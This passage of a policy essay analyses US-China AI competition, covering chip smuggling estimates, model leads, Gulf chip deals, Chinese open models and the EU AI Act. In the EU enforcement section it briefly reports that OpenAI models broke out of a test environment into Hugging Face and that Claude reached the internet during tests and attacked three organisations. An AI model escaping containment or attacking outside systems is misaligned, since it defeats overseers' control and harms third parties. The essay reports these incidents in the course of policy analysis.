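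Smuggled and rented chips greatly affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Grunewald thinks they probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues puts overseas data centres alone at roughly 30 percent. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas compute to grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If Grunewald is right, China would have little more than half as much compute without smuggled and rented chips, and the American advantage would nearly double. The change would be gradual, since chips already in China will keep working for years.

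The largest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the total computing power is probably higher than that of a million H100s.

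SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this estimate, but Nanos and colleagues have published part of the evidence. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that mismatch may be innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are more suspicious. Servers in the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. The firm values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company in the Supermicro smuggling case received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need over 100 megawatts of power. At that price, the estimated 1.5 gigawatts of servers would cost roughly $35 billion. The trade in one year of public figures could thus account for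 about a third of the estimate, and outsiders cannot check the rest.

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese computing power also depend on which chip exports Washington allows. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling. If Nvidia could sell China the Blackwell chip that Trump refused to approve, the ratio would be less than four. The study that Anthropic cites puts it at about eleven under tighter controls, and AI Frontiers put it at nine or more in 2026 without such tightening. Anyone quoting one of these numbers should say which policy it assumes, and whether it counts a year's new chips or all the chips in use.

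### The lead in models

Analysts measure a lead in months by taking the score of the follower's newest model on a test and finding when the leader first reached that score. If an American model first solved 60 percent of a set of programming problems in January and a Chinese model first did so in August, the lead is seven months. A single test can be misleading, so some analysts combine many tests into an index and compare when each side reached the same index score.

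Models that the public cannot use are hard to include in even a good index. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a comparison of models on general sale would have made the American lead look shorter than it was. Distillation can also make the lead look shorter, if a model trained on another model's answers does better on familiar kinds of test than on new work. Leads measured in months are hard to compare across years when progress is speeding up, because six months can cover a much bigger difference in ability in 2026 than it did in 2024.

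Judged simply by release dates, DeepSeek's R1 was about four months behind OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months". In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described as a rival to the leading American models. That is one newspaper's description of a single release, so it is weak evidence by itself, but an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), also described Chinese developers as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals. Over the same period, Huawei's output was falling further behind Nvidia's.

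Expectations changed in November. Two days after BIS announced the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that less access to advanced computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chinese chips cannot quickly make up the shortfall, because the wait for the latest ones is more than a year, according to Kok and colleagues.

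*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 27 November, said that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The American broadcaster CNBC reported that the gap could widen through 2027, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). Tao's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to publicise American success, and quotes a Chinese industry expert who thinks the gap "could persist for quite some time".

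These are forecasts, published when the rule was less than two weeks old. Developers had already trained the models they were about to release, so any effect should appear mainly in models released in 2027. Even a nine-month lead would be shorter than the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's scenario.

### Why the lead has been short

The rough arithmetic applied earlier to Anthropic's paper combines two trends: better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, and the follower's compute doubles every six. At those rates, a follower with one-eleventh of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model in about 12 months. The leads reported so far have been shorter, perhaps partly because Chinese developers had more chips than the controls were supposed to leave them. According to US government and media reports cited by Anthropic, DeepSeek trained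 its latest model on banned American chips. Financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Grunewald, though the company disputes the filings. To the extent that these extra chips explain the shorter leads, better enforcement should lengthen them.

But knowledge also spreads, and chip controls do little to stop it. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's full reasoning but revealed that training a model to reason at length worked very well, so competitors knew which approach to try. DeepSeek published both R1's weights and an account of its training, which left later developers even less to work out. Ideas also spread through research papers and people who change jobs, and distillation lets developers copy some of the results directly. Followers can therefore concentrate on repeating the leader's successful experiments without having to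 fund all the failed ones.

If each new method reaches the follower after about four months, extra compute helps the leader make more discoveries but lengthens its lead only where copying takes more compute than the follower can spare. R1 is a single case, and it came when this kind of training was new and needed fairly little compute. If repeating the leader's latest success comes to require hundreds of thousands of chips, knowing how to do it will be much less useful to a developer without them.

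Many share Ding's worry that the controls will push China to develop its own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) did, and argued that the United States would do better to let its companies sell there. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observed that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened, and that more developers were adapting models to those chips. This timing is consistent with the worry, but as Anthropic points out, Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022.

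Beijing's treatment of the H200 also casts doubt on the Brookings remedy. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal to import the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing still held back 600,000 of them. The simpler explanation is that Beijing wants to keep much of the market for Chinese manufacturers, though it may have been holding out for Blackwell. If it is protecting those manufacturers, offering to sell American chips would do little to slow China's chip industry.

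The Brookings argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory supply as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in performance per chip to grow, and Huawei to remain far behind through 2030. So the controls could succeed throughout the years Anthropic cares about and still leave the United States with a more independent competitor in the 2030s.

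A shortage of chips may also make Chinese developers more efficient. The benefit would be limited, because American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods on far more chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

Some evidence against the importance of compute comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, rather than more compute, had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Seven months earlier, the company's *2028* paper had attributed most of the historical gains to compute. Both statements can be true because the paper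 covered more than a decade, but Kaplan's statement covers the years in which the controls have been in force.

His figure is also within China's reach. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 32,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in about three months. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis assumes that China has the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s set aside for training and research. A Chinese company could therefore probably find enough chips for a training run of that size. It would have more trouble finding chips for the experiments beforehand, or for serving hundreds of millions of users afterwards.

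Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic, argue that finding better algorithms itself takes compute because it requires experiments. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

This reply is convincing about who will discover new methods first, but it does not show how long the discoverer can keep them secret. A country with far more compute could build a long lead if its secrecy were good, but if it were poor, the country would mostly be funding research that its rivals use a few months later. Chip controls can widen the compute gap, but secrecy depends on the developers' own security and on what they choose to publish.

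The November rule should help show how much smuggled and rented chips shortened the American lead, and how much leaked knowledge did. If the controls hold and Chinese models released in late 2027 still trail by only four or five months, leaks will look like the main reason. A lead of a year or more would suggest that the chips had mattered most, but would not prove it, because American companies and officials are also trying to stop distillation.

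## American chips and Chinese open models abroad: whether suppliers set the rules for their customers

Even a short lead in models could give the United States influence over the rules for AI if other countries had to accept American terms to get American chips. Since January 2025, Washington has tried rationing chips worldwide, negotiating with individual governments and promoting packages of American products. Chinese developers have published models that people in almost any country can download and run.

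### The Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule (officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion) a week before leaving office. Its worldwide licence requirement was much stricter for some groups of countries than for others, a system the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) likened to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. The most trusted countries, 18 according to Zipp's *The Final Countdown* (2025), could buy American chips almost without limit. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. Each of the remaining 150 or so, including the Gulf monarchies, had a national cap on the total processing power it could import.

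The Framework also had security terms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes new requirements for storing the chips safely. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a developer also needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model if it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. (Anthropic used fewer for some of its frontier models in 2026, so the threshold would have missed them.)

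These terms dealt with who held the chips and weights, and how securely. This helps safety somewhat, because someone who steals a model can strip out its safeguards. But guarding a model is different from testing whether it is dangerous or limiting how a government uses it to watch its citizens.

No buyer had to comply, because the Trump administration dropped the Framework in May 2025, the month its licensing requirements were due to take effect. Egan thought the Framework had still shown other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. It may also have shown them the danger of depending on one supplier. Egan reports that even close allies were calling for compute from elsewhere, partly because Washington was increasingly using economic pressure.

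### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the same month. The Emirati one included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a twelfth of the number that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia made in 2026. The Saudi one covered more than $80 billion of investment, through agreements between companies. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, justified the exports by the need "to win the AI race", as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recalls. In November 2026 Washington made a similar deal with Qatar for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

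Two months after the first deals, Egan wrote that the two sides were still working out the security measures. She wanted safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicted that Washington would replace the Framework with bilateral agreements. Governments would promise to prevent the diversion of chips and to have sellers check who their customers were. Both promises were meant to keep restricted chips from Chinese companies.

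So the terms under discussion concerned who would have the computing power. The agreements might also contain conditions on surveillance or safety testing, but no such condition has been published, so the deals aren't evidence that a supplier can obtain one. A published condition would be especially informative in the Gulf, because all three buyers are monarchies with few legal limits on how the state may use AI.

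People who hold the first claim also disagree about which country gains influence from the deals. Egan expects it to be the country that supplies the compute. The Carnegie Endowment argued in June 2026 that the countries that host the data centres will decide who controls AI and "what values it contains, how it is used". If Carnegie is right, a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi gives influence to the Emirates.

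Each view probably fits a different stage of the deal. Washington can threaten to withhold next year's 500,000 chips while the Emirates are waiting for them. It has less influence over the chips already in Abu Dhabi, since they will keep working for years.

The November 2026 rule on remote access is the clearest case of a supplier imposing a term on its customers. Operators outside China now risk losing access to American chips if they rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Within weeks, the threat led bankers to stop work on the loan for ByteDance's data centre in Malaysia, even though no Malaysian law had changed.

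### The American AI export programme

The third approach is to promote American exports. A 2025 executive order lets groups of American companies apply to offer a "full-stack" package of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. Participants get faster export licence reviews, and Chinese companies and technologies are ineligible, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

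Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the government chose 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce calls the packages a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers.

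William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, hopes the programme will help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". But the known conditions apply to the sellers, who must leave Chinese products out of their packages. A customer who orders a package would get the built-in behaviour of American models, and perhaps the developers' usual terms of use. Neither requires a government to write any particular law or to test models before using them.

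A former official who helped write the executive order says in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that the main aim was the more modest one of getting AI data centres built in other countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, the programme would give Washington little to bargain with, because a foreign government has no reason to change its surveillance laws in return for a sale that was already going ahead.

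### China's open models and governance proposals

China's open-weight models are cheap and come with few conditions. According to Talisman's *When the Commons Disappears*, DeepSeek charged $0.43 to process a million input tokens (short pieces of text), while Anthropic charged $4.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's price for output was 28 times DeepSeek's.

Chinese models are popular by several measures, but each covers only part of the market. Talisman gives download figures from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

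| Measure | Result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, to February 2026 (Talisman) | China 41%, United States 36.5% | Downloads of published models | Closed models such as Claude, and whether anyone uses the copies |
| OpenRouter usage, April 2026 (Asia Society) | Four of the six most-used models were Chinese | Text that models process through this marketplace | Developers' own apps and services, and copies that companies run themselves |
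| Artificial Analysis ranking, around the end of 2025 (ChinaFile) | Six of the top 20 models were Chinese, and nine of the top 15 open ones | Performance on tests | Use of any kind |

These figures suggest that China leads in open models. They do not show that most AI users use a Chinese model, because the most popular American models are closed. They also contain little information about which countries are choosing Chinese technology. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that people across Africa have adopted Chinese models far more than American ones, but he was discussing open models and giving an impression rather than a count.

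A country can adopt a Chinese model without using Chinese infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google began offering DeepSeek-R1 on their cloud services soon after its release. Most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia's chips, according to the Asia Society, although their developers hope to eventually export a complete Chinese system. For now, a country that adopts DeepSeek may well add to demand for American hardware.

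China has also proposed international rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for open sharing of basic AI resources. Premier Li Qiang promised to share more open-source technology with other countries and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. That September, China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to War on the Rocks, the framework treats national sovereignty as a key principle and counts threats to "ideological safety" among AI's risks. An article in Lawfare describes China's agenda as a danger to free expression around the world.

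The principle of sovereignty is an odd example of a supplier imposing norms, because a government that accepts it agrees that foreigners should not interfere in how it runs its own AI. That freedom is a real danger to people whose governments want to censor them, but a government could also use it to pass a strict privacy law that Chinese companies dislike.

Several governments have set their own rules for DeepSeek. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan restricted its use on official devices, mostly because of worries about security and data going to China. German officials asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Companies that download the model can avoid the data problem because their copy does not connect to Chinese servers.

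### Whether values travel with the technology

Ding's comparison between AI and the internet comes from Mueller and Yoo's *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (2023), a study of China's proposals for internet standards. In 2019 Huawei asked the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to start planning a new basic protocol for the internet (the shared rules computers use to exchange data). The Financial Times reported that this "New IP" would "bake authoritarianism" into the network, and objections from several countries defeated the proposal.

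Mueller and Yoo doubt that the New IP protocol would have spread repression. China already censors the existing internet effectively by licensing providers, controlling connections to other countries and holding companies liable for what their users post. A government without these controls would not gain them by adopting a protocol. For example, New IP might have allowed a network to attach a personal identifier to every packet of data, but this would be of little use to the police unless internet providers already kept accurate records of who their subscribers were.

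Mueller and Yoo point out that the open internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect a Chinese-style internet to increase repression under governments that are not already authoritarian. They also note that the UN agency cannot force anyone to adopt a standard. China's proposed AI organisation would probably have the same weakness.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A model's developer has much more influence over content than a protocol's designers do, because the model writes the text itself, while a protocol only transmits what people write. AI could also replace some of the apparatus that Mueller and Yoo describe, since software can read messages that a government lacks the staff to read.

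Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to "uphold core socialist values", and ChinaFile describes the effect on DeepSeek-R1. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked the model more than 600 questions that Beijing would consider sensitive. It left fewer than 2 percent unanswered, but in over 11 percent of cases its answer did not match the question or its own prior reasoning. Such slanted answers probably influence users more than refusals do, because the slant is harder to notice.

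Foreign users can avoid much of this by running a downloaded copy, because the censorship applies mainly in DeepSeek's own app and website. Some bias from training remains. Within weeks of R1's release, Perplexity released a version it had retrained to try to remove that bias as well. ChinAI mentions no such retraining for Perplexity's other Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. If there was none, Perplexity's subscribers got whatever political slant Kimi's developer had built in.

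Retraining takes skill and money, and many businesses have little reason to bother. An editor quoted by ChinaFile points out that a company's customers are more likely to ask "Where is my order?" than to ask about Taiwan. The slant may therefore remain in many products without affecting what people use them for, though it would matter much more in a school or a news service.

On broader moral questions, a model's country of origin seems to make little difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave models from both countries two questionnaires, one on moral foundations and one from the World Values Survey, and compared their answers with those of Chinese and American people. All the models answered more like the Americans. This may be because developers everywhere train on largely the same data, as an investor told ChinaFile. Questionnaire answers may not predict how a model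 behaves in other settings, but the result suggests that someone who adopts a Chinese model may get Beijing's position on Taiwan and fairly American moral views.

### Exported surveillance

The best evidence that technology can spread authoritarian practices comes from surveillance systems. Drexel writes that Chinese "smart cities", which use AI to help run a city, are spreading across poorer countries and bringing surveillance designed for authoritarian control. Beijing also exports its tools for controlling the internet to other autocracies. The Diplomat's *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards* (2021) adds that widespread adoption helps Chinese companies in standards negotiations, because they can cite it as proof that their specifications are good. That would give a supplier influence over technical standards even if none of its customers shared its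 values.

Mueller and Yoo could accept most of this, because their conclusion leaves out governments that are already authoritarian. They cite research which found that domestic politics is the main cause of digital repression, even where Chinese companies supply the tools cheaply. The harder cases are governments that want to watch their opponents but could not previously afford to. A cheap system could let such a government do what it already wanted to do. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to compare the change in repression after a purchase with the trend in similar countries that did not buy. Drexel offers no such comparison.

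American technology has helped authoritarian governments too. Drexel says that American companies were indispensable in building China's system of digital control, and concludes that a technology does not automatically carry the values of the society that made it. Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi can likewise analyse footage of protesters as easily as hospital scans.

### Which norms suppliers have been able to impose

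The United States has shown that it can limit who else uses the chips its foreign customers buy. It could do this because those customers need further shipments and Washington was willing to lose some sales to keep chips from China. American suppliers also have some influence over technical standards, as Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia shows, but this influence came from the quality of the products and had little to do with government terms.

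It is harder to say whether the United States could also use compute to obtain conditions on safety or civil liberties, because Washington does not seem to have made them a priority. The terms it is known to have sought from buyers concerned security, China and the American lead. An administration that rejected Anthropic's limits on its own use of Claude was unlikely to demand similar limits from Abu Dhabi. Perhaps a different administration could have obtained them. But the first claim, at least in Anthropic's version, depends on the leading country being willing to ask for such conditions as well as able to get them.

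Chinese developers have spread some behaviour abroad by building it into their open models, and it lasts until someone has a reason to remove it. They cannot enforce anything further on people who run downloaded copies, because they cannot recall a published model. There is no clear case of the United States or China getting a customer to adopt its laws or safety practices. When governments restricted DeepSeek, customers were setting rules for a supplier, and some of them, such as Australia and the Czech Republic, have no frontier developers of their own.

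## The EU AI Act: binding rules from a bloc without the compute lead

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, is much broader than the government restrictions on DeepSeek, which mostly dealt with one company's app. It applies to every company selling AI in the EU's 27 member countries, including the American developers of frontier models. If setting rules required a lead in compute, those developers should be able to ignore the Act.

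The EU is far behind in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project that favours building more data centres in Europe, assumes that Europe now has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. That figure includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Britain, so the EU's own share is smaller.

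Europe also has few frontier developers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* reports that by June 2025 developers worldwide had trained 33 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. Two were European, both from the French company Mistral. *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, reports one European model among the top 64 language models in November 2026. But Europe produces about a quarter of the world's GDP, according to Europe 2031, so its share of the world economy is about five times its share of compute. This gap makes it possible to distinguish the influence of Europe's market from that of its chips.

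### What developers have to do

The most relevant parts of the Act here cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on sale by then. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

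The Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, the EU's executive, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and reduce any risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

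The Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, so the Act probably covers the company's main models. As methods improve, capable models will need fewer operations, and more of them will fall below the threshold. At the rate of progress Egan cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The Commission can respond by designating capable models below the threshold or by changing the threshold.

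### The Brussels effect and its conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to follow its rules. If making a separate product for that market would cost more than it saves, the company follows the same rules everywhere, even where no government requires it. When the EU required phones to charge through a USB-C port, for example, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide.

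Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The target must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and the product must be hard to split into regional versions. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The EU's main strength is the size of its market. A developer that left would lose about 450 million fairly rich consumers to its competitors. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A large developer that earns more than 3 percent of its revenue in the EU would therefore lose more revenue in a year by leaving than it would pay in the largest single fine.

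Enforcement is more doubtful. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on safety, according to the journalist Ana Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people. It also has a panel of 60 outside experts. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code. But most people who know how to test a frontier model work for or near the companies that make them, and the EU's programme to build up its testing capacity is not due to be operational until 2027. The EU's shortage of frontier developers probably does hurt enforcement, because regulators have fewer experienced people to hire.

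The rules are stricter than American federal law, since the US government has moved towards deregulation, partly to stay ahead of China. They look less demanding compared with what the leading developers already do. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act became law. Rules that mostly require companies to continue their existing practices can prevent backsliding, but they give companies little that is new to spread to other countries.

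A developer cannot escape the Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act's powers cover any general-purpose model offered in the EU, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes. But it can decline to offer the model there. Meta's licences for some Llama models withheld rights from people and companies in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, seems to take this possibility seriously. In her July 2026 *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she insisted that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans "must have access to use them".

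Whether AI meets the last condition, that the product be hard to divide, depends on the requirement. Software is easier to vary by country than a charging port. When another EU law made Apple accept rival app stores on iPhones, Apple at first did so only in the EU. An AI company could likewise show a warning, or refuse a request, only when the user is in Europe. Testing is harder to divide, because the results of a test for biological risks apply in every country where the developer sells the same model. Disclosure is also hard to divide, because anyone in the world can read a training summary published for Europeans.

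The Act requires developers to evaluate an advanced model before it goes on the EU market, but they can still release it in the United States first and finish the European work later. Americans would then get the model without the extra tests. This makes the Brussels effect weakest in a close race, when a few weeks matter most to the developer.

### The code of practice

Because the Act states its duties in general terms, the Commission had independent experts write a more detailed code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show this another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and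 smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

Most of the leading American developers signed the code of practice. Kroet (2025) reported that the first group of 26 companies included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Some small companies have since dropped off the list, but these six were still on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page in September 2026.

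Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", as TechInformed reported. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had still not signed in September 2026. All of these companies remain subject to the Act if they offer models in the EU.

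The signatures show that American companies think the European market is worth some administrative work. They are weaker evidence that any company became more careful, since a company can sign because it already follows most of the code. Washington's reaction may be more revealing. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Days earlier, the White House had declared that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards.

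### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission could talk to developers about their duties but could not punish them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, issue fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Its staff still prefer to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", the term used in the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission says these dialogues had already been under way for a year and aimed to improve how developers assess and reduce risks.

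The first test came quickly, when OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Tech Policy Press reported that a European association of small technology companies had complained about Europe's silence on the Hugging Face intrusion.

Later in August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. A company can be fined just for refusing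 to answer such a request. Among other things, Virkkunen's officials have asked developers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

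The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research and for testing a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU cannot punish a company for damage done while testing for dangerous behaviour, even though it can require such tests.

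### What the EU delayed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce these rules, the EU postponed others. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed the delay as part of a campaign to make European companies more competitive, though the technical standards companies needed for compliance were also late.

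Competitive pressure weakened the Act, but mainly where it would have burdened Europe's own businesses. The duties for frontier developers, most of them American, took effect on time. An industry may be easier to regulate when most of it is abroad. In 2023 the French and German governments tried to soften the planned rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. If Europe had had more such companies, it might have passed a weaker law. If so, a lead in compute can make a government less willing to regulate even as it gives that government more influence.

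### Rules from American states

The United States has binding rules for frontier developers too, but they come from state governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy was moving the other way. Three of the resulting laws concern frontier models:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
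- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

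The penalties are much smaller than Europe's. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. But California has leverage over developers that Brussels lacks, because many of them have their headquarters and staff there. That leverage is closer to what the first claim describes, though the chips are often in other states.

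None of this supports the White House's version of the claim. The state laws came from inside the leading country, but its national government did not want most of them.

### Practice outside Europe, and the limits of the Act

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer changing its safety practice outside the EU because of the Act. The best candidate is xAI, which accepted the safety chapter while objecting to the others and sells the same models outside the EU, but nobody has shown which tests, if any, it added as a result. Developers may have changed more than outsiders can see, because their talks with the AI Office are private. Any change since January 2026 could also be a response to California's law, which requires some of the same things.

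The Act is therefore good evidence that a bloc can write binding rules for frontier AI without leading in compute, and can get foreign developers to accept them. There is much weaker evidence that those rules change what developers do outside the bloc. A clear example would be a developer that added a test to satisfy the AI Office and then held back a release in every country because of the result.

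Washington might also use its lead in compute against the rules. Fortune noted that large European fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump before the AI Office gained its new powers. Most European AI runs on American chips, and the abandoned Diffusion Framework would have capped chip imports for 17 of the EU's 27 members. The EU could make threats of its own, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If Brussels ever dropped a case for fear of losing chips, that would support the first claim.

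The Act has little force over much of what worries people about frontier AI. A developer can use a model internally for months, perhaps to build its successor, before offering it to Europeans, and the research exemption may cover much of that period. The Commission can order a company to withdraw an open-weight model but cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The Act also excludes military and national-security uses, so it would not stop the French army from using a Mistral model for the purposes that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

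## Mathematical models of racing: when a rival makes a developer take more risk

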